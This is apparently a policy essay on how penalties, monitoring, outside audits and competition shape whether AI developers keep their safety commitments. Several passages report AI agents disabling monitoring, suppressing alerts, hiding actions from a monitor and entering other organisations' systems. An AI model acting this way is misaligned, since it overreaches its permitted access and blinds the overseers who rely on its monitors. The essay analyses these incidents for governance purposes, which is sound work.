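The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the experiment had taken place as described. He complained, in remarks quoted by Econlib, that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment with ten centres, recorded each family separately, and got the managers' permission for Rubinstein to call them. Lateness again rose after the fine began and did not fall when it ended. The increase was largest among families who had been late most often at the start. If those parents felt least guilty about being late, this fits the information explanation better than crowding out, which should affect people with strong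 motives most.

The follow-up is a short note by the same researchers, and others have found different results. When researchers described the day-care situation to people online, a fine made respondents less likely to say they would be late, though answering a survey is much easier than leaving work on time. A French city that fined late parents also got the opposite result from Haifa. The city had consulted parents, explained the burden on staff, scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the family's income, and kept the option of excluding a child. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that a small, known penalty may replace a vaguer fear of something worse, but not that fines generally increase breaches.

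### Likely detection against severe punishment

The parents in Haifa knew the staff would notice if they were late. Most breaches of safety commitments are much less visible, and the inequality implies that regulators can make up for the lower chance of detection with larger penalties. A 50% chance of losing $2 million and a 5% chance of losing $20 million both give an expected penalty of $1 million.

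Feldman reports that Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues found frequent inspections with low fines more effective than rare inspections with high fines, even when the expected cost was the same. Across their four studies, 816 students and online participants faced repeated temptations to break a rule. *How to Punish a Corporation*, a review of behavioural research, similarly concludes that raising the chance of being caught and convicted matters far more than imposing larger fines or longer sentences, although it calls the wider literature on deterring individuals largely inconclusive.

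*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020), a field study, used speed cameras to follow more than a million cars over several years. After drivers received a ticket, their speeding fell by a third and repeat offences fell by 70%, while a higher fine added little. The ticket probably changed drivers' beliefs about p, since they now knew that the cameras worked and led to fines.

The severity of a penalty can matter too. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of being caught rose. Drivers may have noticed the higher fine and taken it seriously, whereas people often know little about the penalties for less familiar offences.

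A large company has lawyers who know the penalties and can calculate an expected loss, so it may weigh severity more accurately than a driver does. But its executives still have to guess the probability of being penalised, and they have few past cases to guess from. The first enforcement action against any AI developer could therefore change the whole industry's estimate of that probability, as a first ticket seems to change a driver's. Raising a maximum penalty that no regulator has ever imposed would probably change behaviour less.

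### What a breach could cost an AI developer

SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap for companies with turnover above €500 million, which include the largest developers.

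The table applies these ceilings to a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion. That round figure is within the range that press reports gave for the largest AI companies in 2026, based on numbers the companies had not confirmed. The table also includes the $2,500 civil penalty that California is seeking from OpenAI for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and uses the 20% detection probability from the earlier worked example.

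| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time needed to earn it | Expected penalty at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law, one violation | $2,500 | under 2 seconds | $500 |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | about 10 minutes | $200,000 |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days | $300 million |

In that example, waiting three weeks for outside testers cost $10 million. A single SB 53 penalty could not outweigh this cost even if detection were certain, but the EU maximum would outweigh it at any detection probability above 0.7%. These are maximum penalties, and a regulator may impose far less. The Unfair Competition Law penalty also depends on how many violations a court counts. If the court treated every misleading statement to every customer as a separate violation, 4,000 of them would bring the penalty to $10 million, and 400,000 to $1 billion.

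Developers might treat a $1 million fine as a price, as a mark of blame, or as neither. If they treat it as a price, they would gladly pay it when it costs less than an expensive delay would. The Haifa parents apparently decided that the fine was the worst that could happen to them. A developer's lawyers might advise the same about the fine under SB 53 if no other law applied, but California's suit against OpenAI under a different statute makes that advice hard to defend.

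Public blame could hurt a developer much more than the payment. Feldman argues that a fine differs from an ordinary price because it can bring stigma, damage to reputation and sometimes a criminal record. A company publicly found to have broken its own safety rules could lose government contracts or face a stronger lawsuit later. That loss belongs in F, and it depends on whether customers hear about the finding and care. If the company settles quietly without admitting anything, the fine probably won't affect its decisions or mark it as blameworthy. Nobody has tested how AI companies respond, so a forecaster should count the $1 million as almost nothing and estimate the consequences of publicity separately.

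### Lawsuits over broken promises

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, and its allegations are still untested. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that the company misled the public. He also argues that its conduct endangered people badly enough to be a "public nuisance", a claim that does not depend on OpenAI having made any promise. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

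One remedy the state seeks, the surrender of profits, ties the company's loss to what it gained, unlike a fixed fine. But it is a weak deterrent by itself if detection is uncertain. A company that saves $10 million by breaking a promise, and has a 20% chance of having to hand that money back, expects to lose only $2 million. The penalty would have to be five times the saving for the expected loss to equal it. A court order to change practices could matter more than the money, because OpenAI could not rewrite the order the way it can rewrite its own promises.

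In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and correct misaligned behaviour by its models. Its spokesperson pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions or goals. He said the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. That office, which had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

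Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents working inside it had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If candid reports become evidence in lawsuits, other developers have a reason to publish less, which would lower p. Suppose a stronger threat of litigation doubles F from $20 million to $40 million but makes companies so secretive that p falls from 20% to 8%. The expected penalty then drops from $4 million to $3.2 million. Courts and regulators could limit this effect by treating companies that disclose a breach more leniently than those that hide one.

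The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could make a similar deception argument nationwide. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It has long applied this rule to companies that broke their privacy policies. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises outside testing before every release and then skips it has deceived its customers, even though no law required the testing.

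The argument is strongest for specific statements about present practice. It is weaker for a sincere promise about the future that the company later abandoned, or for a pledge to governments that consumers never relied on. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken the order. Deception law therefore adds little to F for a first breach but can add a lot for a second. It also does not apply to a developer that promised nothing, so strict enforcement could make companies less willing to promise.

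### Rewards for those who comply

Rewards can also crowd out motives. *Why Motives Matter* (2014) describes a survey in which Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste facility in their area. About half agreed without compensation, but only a quarter did when offered between $2,175 and $6,525. Just 6% took the size of the offer as a sign of greater risk, so Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had weakened people's public spirit.

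A company deciding whether to apply for a tax credit is already making a commercial decision, so the credit probably has less intrinsic motivation to crowd out than a payment to Swiss residents would. Feldman also thinks that rewards may undermine voluntary compliance less than fines do. But losing a reward carries little stigma, so rewards are less useful than fines for marking a breach as wrong.

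Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues for rewards partly because American politicians are reluctant to impose new mandates. He proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies already had enough money, and he believes the credit worked by changing where they spent it. The main objection is that auditors may be unable to tell safety research from work that makes a model more capable. Arbel replies that companies already have strong reasons to invest in capability and would gain little by cheating for a modest subsidy, but he underestimates how easily a company could relabel research it was going to do anyway. Because the credit would depend on research spending, a developer could also claim it in full while breaking a promise to delay a release.

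Procurement preference, in which a government favours suppliers that meet safety standards, is tied more closely to the commitments themselves. Arbel suggests priority in federal purchasing and faster security clearance for companies that demonstrate safety leadership. A government can refuse to buy without proving a violation in court, and a large contract could add more to r, the gain from complying, than SB 53 adds to F. But this works only while the government values safety above getting the most capable model quickly, and it gives the government little influence over a developer that sells mainly to private customers.

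Insurers could charge less to developers that let outsiders verify their safeguards. An insurer has good reason to check those safeguards because it will have to pay if there is an accident. But insurers need data on past losses to set prices, and there is hardly any for the gravest AI risks. They may therefore exclude those risks from the policy or charge every developer the same, and in either case a developer gets no discount for guarding against them.

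Legislatures could also protect developers that follow an approved standard from some lawsuits. This would reward caution directly, and might be worth more than any tax credit to a company worried about enormous damages. But it also lowers F for any harm the standard doesn't cover, and removes a reason to do more than the standard requires. Arbel describes a milder version, in which good practices become evidence of what counts as "reasonable care" in a negligence case. A developer that followed them would have a strong defence but no immunity, so it would still have to worry about dangers the standard missed.

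## How monitoring and outside evaluation change behaviour

Penalties and most rewards depend on somebody finding out what a developer, an employee or a user did. Suppose a developer has promised to keep its models off the open internet during tests, and an engineer short of time switches off the filter that blocks outside connections. For this to be corrected, the monitoring system has to record the connection, a reviewer has to recognise the record as a breach, the news has to reach someone with the authority to stop the test, and that person has to stop it. The table gives an invented probability for each of these four steps, assuming the earlier ones succeeded.

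| Step | What has to happen | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The monitor records the connection | 80% | 80% |
| Recognising | A reviewer identifies a breach | 70% | 56% |
| Telling | The news reaches someone who can stop the test | 75% | 42% |
| Acting | That person stops it in time | 60% | 25% |

Each of the four steps is more likely to succeed than to fail, but the chance of correction is the product of all four, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.6, or about 25%. The detection probability p in the compliance inequality is the product of the first three, or 42%. An offender who knows that managers often ignore reports will be less afraid of a penalty than the 42% implies.

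Improving a single step has a limited effect. If reviewers recognised every recorded breach, the chance of correction would rise to 36%. If the company instead added a second monitoring team, equally good, fully independent of the first and reporting to the same manager, the chance would rise to about 40%. More teams could never raise it above 60%, because the manager stops the test in only 60% of the cases she hears about.

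The Hugging Face incident involved failures of both detection and communication. Monitors were inactive, and one team noticed warning signs that the company's leaders did not know about. Better monitors would have fixed only the detection problem.

### Taxpayers and call-centre staff

In Denmark, employers report wages to the tax authority and banks report interest, while self-employed people report much of their own income. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) used this difference in an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. Auditors found that people had evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but on around 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported.

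The next year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, telling some that it would certainly audit them and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. Both the letters and the previous year's audits led people to declare more self-reported income, and the threat of a certain audit had a larger effect than the 50% threat. Neither the letters nor the audits changed how much people declared of the income that third parties also reported, because those declarations were already almost entirely accurate. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes evade so little mainly because they are unable to, rather than unwilling.

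For AI, this suggests asking who else holds a record of the promised act. When a developer promises outside testing before a release, the testers know whether it happened and how long they had, so the developer could not misstate either without their knowing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with its Astra model and that it received four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. A promise to take internal warnings seriously leaves no such record outside the company, so it resembles self-reported income.

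The Danish study shows how people respond on average, but employees can differ greatly. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) studied a company whose staff phoned people to ask for donations. Staff earned more when they recorded more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some. The company called back some of the supposed donors to check. At several sites, it varied how many of the detected false pledges it reported to supervisors, but kept a full count itself. The researchers could therefore compare how much staff cheated with how much monitoring they appeared to face.

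In one study, many employees cheated more when monitoring seemed to weaken, as expected if people act out of self-interest, but a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour. Those who cheated more tended to think their employer was unfair and uncaring. The study cannot prove that fair treatment makes people honest, since dishonest people may also judge their employers more harshly. A forecaster can still look for signs that an AI company's staff think its leaders treat them badly or do not take safety seriously, because gaps in monitoring are then more likely to matter.

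### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Outside auditors can fail to report what they find if they have a reason to keep quiet. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required certain polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator and covering 473 plants. For about half the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

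Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot). Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

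This study is closer to the AI case than most of the evidence so far, because the subjects were firms. But it tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the random assignment, the central payment or the repeat measurements. The regulator could also shut a plant, and a technician could measure its emissions again. An evaluator's judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its users is much harder to verify.

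In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers report that roughly doubling the number of inspections at Gujarat plants had little effect on average pollution. The regulator mostly punished extreme offenders, and its inspectors had already been targeting many of those. The extra inspections raised the chance of detecting a breach but rarely led to action.

### The cost of distrust

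Monitoring can also offend the people being monitored. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), one player received 120 points and chose how many to give to a partner, who received double that amount. The partner could first set a minimum or leave the choice free. When the available minimum was 10 points, players gave an average of 23 if left free and 17.5 if the minimum was imposed. The minimum stopped the most selfish players from giving nothing, but it led others to give less than they otherwise would have.

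Givers reacted less badly when the experimenters had set the minimum, which suggests that they resented the partner's distrust more than the minimum itself. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) later repeated the experiment four times with 476 students and found that negative reactions to control were mostly small and usually did not outweigh its benefits.

Monitoring seems most likely to crowd out good conduct when a manager singles out particular people, when those people were already doing more than the minimum, and when the check is too weak to stop serious offenders. It is more likely to protect good conduct when it covers everyone and when careful people would otherwise lose out to careless ones. Suppose one team at an AI company spends two weeks on safety tests while another skips them and launches first. A record of every team's tests lets the careful team see that others are doing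 their share. For conditional cooperators, this raises q, the share of others they believe to be complying. These conditions are inferred from laboratory games and the call-centre study, and nobody has tested them on AI staff.

### Black sheep or scapegoats

Outsiders have to interpret what monitoring finds. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) models an authority that sees how many offenders an inspector catches, but not how hard the inspector looks or how many people offend. In an invented example, 100 employees could each gain from breaking a rule. Their gains are spread evenly between zero and $10,000, and anyone caught loses $10,000. Each employee breaks the rule if the gain is greater than the expected loss.

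| Chance of catching each offender | Employees who offend | Offenders caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 |

The authority sees 16 offenders caught whether the inspector is strict or lax. Under strict monitoring, the 16 are most of the few employees who offend (black sheep), while under lax monitoring they are an unlucky minority of the many who do (scapegoats). An inspector paid by results will choose the lax 20% level because it produces the same 16 catches for less effort. No payment based only on the number of catches can induce her to monitor above the 50% level, so at least half of the employees will offend.

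An inspector who cares strongly about preventing misconduct might choose the 80% monitoring level without being asked. A bounty for each offender she catches would then give her a reason to monitor less, since moving to 50% would raise the number of offenders from 20 to 50 and her catches from 16 to 25. Raising the fine can also backfire in this model, because it deters people and leaves fewer to catch, so the authority may have to accept less monitoring.

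Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) found a similar problem in *Both eyes open*, a game model of private regulators that AI companies hire to show that they meet government targets. If governments reward these regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies adjust their behaviour to how closely the regulators look. The regulators then earn little when companies behave well, so they have little reason to invest in better tests. In the model, a better approach is to pay regulators unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. This requires someone to check the regulators' work, much as technicians checked the auditors' work in Gujarat.

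The same ambiguity affects comparisons between AI companies. California's attorney general says that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic has reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These figures measure different things, but even if they measured the same thing, they would not show which company is safer. A lab that detects only 2% of its incidents and publishes the four it finds has had 200, twice as many as a lab that detects 80% and publishes all 80. Buechel and Muehlheusser's result about deterrence applies less well to AI agents, which may not weigh the chance of punishment as employees do.

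To interpret a company's incident count, a forecaster needs to know how many test runs the company monitored and whether the company or a victim noticed each incident first. Companies can also plant breaches and report what share their monitors catch. Another way to estimate how many incidents were missed is to compare two independent searches of the same records. If a company's monitors find 40 incidents, outsiders find 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the outsiders found 30% of the company's 40. If they found the same share of all incidents, there were about 100. The true total is probably higher, since both searches tend to find the most obvious cases.

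METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's monitoring system more directly between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide many of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. If OpenAI's count of incidents rises after such repairs, the cause may be better detection, so a forecaster should check before treating the rise as evidence of worse conduct.

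### The White House Accord and Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of checks. A developer should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team that makes sure these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of these groups and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

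The first three layers are meant for seeing and recognising problems, while the board committee receives reports and makes someone responsible for acting on them. The design is sensible on paper, but the accord creates no regulatory requirement, and President Trump, who called it morally binding, said that AI companies should police themselves. Outsiders can easily confirm that a committee exists, but will find it much harder to learn whether it has ever made management stop something.

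In mid-September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor that works inside the company. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide reports that the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training and speak with staff.

Anthropic chose Accenture to evaluate it and pays for the work. Since December 2025, the two companies have also run a joint business group that helps sell Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of Anthropic's fee, but a harsh report could damage this valuable partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies a similar principle to financial auditors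 by barring them from selling many other services to the public companies they audit.

Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled. It is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. These evaluators would not depend on developers for fees, but they would still face some pressure to please them. METR, which says it takes no payment from AI companies, disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products still give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. AI developers decide who gets access next time, so they can punish a critical evaluator by refusing to work with it again, which plants in the Gujarat experiment could not do to their auditors.

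### OpenAI's November agreements

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment and give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with relevant expertise and a specific task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, on agreed models, periods and questions |
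| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run in the first phase; terms for a second study not settled |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks, with selected models and tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

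Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually detailed terms for its pilot with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

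Apollo Research's staff can examine training code and data, but OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that no assessor can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

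Transluce and Apollo write their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. Transluce may not publish any results on models that exist only inside the company, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full report. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under another term, quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

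These rights to explain what is missing improve on the summer's METR and Redwood pilot. In that pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's freedom to describe its working conditions an essential part of the agreement. Readers who know that Apollo could not examine something will not assume that it was examined and found to be fine.

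OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect it against blind spots. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presents the new assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. But AI companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles that OpenAI set out in September include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is reasonable for a weakness that hackers could exploit, but less so for evidence that a company ignored a warning.

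OpenAI told the broadcaster that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. He is one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed in a dispute over sharing information with outside evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. Korbak's dismissal gives him reason to be critical, and the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

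Transluce, which has less reason to criticise an agreement it has just signed, also states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The November terms therefore fall short of what Altman promised. They could still be a first step towards it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

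Screening assessors is easier to defend than restricting them to a list of approved employees. Screening protects secrets. The list may also stop assessors from learning about unrelated projects, but it lets OpenAI keep them away from the people most likely to tell them about a problem. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Nightingale researchers' warning that the restrictions could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion. A forecaster would learn little about OpenAI's models from an inconclusive report, but would learn something about the company's willingness to be checked from the list of refusals.

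### Reviews of compliance and legal duties to have them

Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They mainly examine models and the tools for testing and monitoring them. Transluce's planned follow-up comes closest, because it would look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

A third-party compliance review would address the gap directly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) defines it as an independent assessment of whether a company adheres to its own safety framework. The review does not judge whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews by the time the paper appeared. The paper suggests answers to six design questions at three levels of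 ambition. The table shows the lowest and highest levels.

| Question | Minimal review | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts it? | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with experts in the field |
| What do they examine? | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports, staff interviews, code and monitoring systems |
| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a detailed list of controls drawn from it |
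| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | A summary, with detailed results for key stakeholders |
| What follows from a breach? | No delay to any action | Delays to certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
| When does it happen? | At no fixed time | Every 12 months |

The minimal review would do little to make correction more likely. Its reviewers would see documents but not conduct, outsiders would not learn the result, and the company would not have to delay anything. An intermediate version adds interviews with staff, who sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not told senior management. Even an annual comprehensive review could come too late for a developer that releases several models a year. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by events, and a review before each major release would fit promises about releases better.

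Reviews have drawbacks, which partly explain why companies prefer lighter ones. They take up managers' and lawyers' time, and reviewers may leak secrets or weaken security. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest limiting what each reviewer can open, recording which files they read, and vetting reviewers as the company vets new employees. A review could also give false assurance, especially if employees censor themselves in interviews.

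A company can call anything from a document check to a long investigation an independent audit. AVERI, an institute that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels in a framework with 47 co-authors, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If auditors stated which level they had reached, readers could more easily judge how much weight to give a favourable report.

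Most outside evaluation depends on the developer's consent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal mandates would change this. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no such laws existed, and that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them. Illinois, however, has adopted an audit requirement for large AI developers. Such a requirement stops a company from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but it does not by itself make the auditor independent. The law also required the plants in Gujarat to have audits, but the auditors they hired reported false readings until somebody else chose them, paid them and checked their work.

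## How competition between labs wears down or sustains restraint

An audit can establish whether a developer kept its promise, but it does not make the promise easier to keep. That depends partly on rivals. If a lab's leaders expect competitors to shorten their safety tests, they may shorten their own even though they care about safety. A delay loses them more business when a rival can take their customers in the meantime, which raises c in the compliance inequality. The delay also protects the public less if another company is about to release an equally dangerous model. This lowers a, which measures what the leaders would give up to prevent harm, even at a purely altruistic lab. Conditional cooperators have another reason to stop complying, because each lab that stops lowers q.

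### One departure from a group of six

A lab's threshold is the number of other labs that must comply before it will. The developer in the earlier example kept its promise as long as it believed at least 25% of its rivals kept theirs, so with five rivals its threshold is two. If the delay cost $12 million instead of $10 million, it would need to believe at least 75% kept theirs, which raises its threshold to four.

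Suppose that six labs have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where a lab's threshold is the number of other labs that must comply for it to keep complying. While all six comply, each sees five others complying and has no reason to stop. Then a new owner takes over the lab with the threshold of 0 and ends its safety programme. Each remaining lab now sees only four others complying, so the lab that needs five stops. The rest then see three, so the lab that needs four stops too. The labs with thresholds of 3, 2 and 1 follow in turn until nobody complies.

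If the thresholds are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the same departure doesn't cause any other lab to leave, because each remaining lab still has four others in the group and none needs more than two. Any three labs could leave without a fourth following.

Every lab in both groups complies until the first departure, so a forecaster could not tell from past compliance alone which group is fragile. The effect of a departure also depends on which lab leaves. If the lab with the threshold of 5 leaves the first group, the other five stay, but losing the lab that would have complied alone would do that group the most damage.

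### Punishing free riders

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested how cooperation changes over time in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Their game had the same payoffs as the Zurich game described earlier, with 20 tokens per player in each round, but it lasted ten rounds. When the same four people stayed together, average contributions fell to about 3 tokens by the last round. In another ten rounds, players could see what each member had given and pay to reduce that member's earnings, and the average in the last round was about 18 tokens. Punishment also raised contributions when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so that a punisher gained nothing from a free rider's later improvement. The final averages in those groups were about 2 tokens without punishment and 12 with it.

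Punishment has limits even in laboratory experiments. Both the punisher and the punished lose money, so punishment can leave a group worse off until its members start cooperating. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) also ran a similar game in 16 places around the world and found that in some of them players often punished people who had given more than they themselves had, which kept cooperation low.

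AI labs are in a harder position than these students, who could see exactly how much each person contributed. A lab can criticise a rival or stop sharing safety research with it, but it cannot impose a fine. Its most powerful response is to start racing as well, which endangers everyone.

### What the race models assume and find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and otherwise there is a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards rivals.

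If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution takes two steps. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth e times the safety level. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team, one of n, would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

safety = μ/(en)

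or full safety if μ is at least en. The table applies the model's formulas to the case where μ is 2, so that differences in skill can be twice as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
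| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these examples, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity and more information. Public information is dangerous because a leader who knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. With enmity (e) at 1, a leader whose capability is 0.3 above the runner-up's chooses a safety level of only 30%.

A lab can have high enmity (e) without hating a competitor, because leaders who believe the competitor would handle powerful AI recklessly also place little value on its success. Concern for the public can therefore make a lab race harder. But each team in this model chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do.

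Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond to each other. Two profit-maximising firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with safety research without government intervention or moral motives. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

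Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and that safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. If both firms slow development to match safety, they give up 10 percentage points of profit growth a year. Pacing themselves this way is worth more to both than racing if racing carries an effective disaster risk above about 10% a year. Even then, they may not do it, because each might still gain by moving first.

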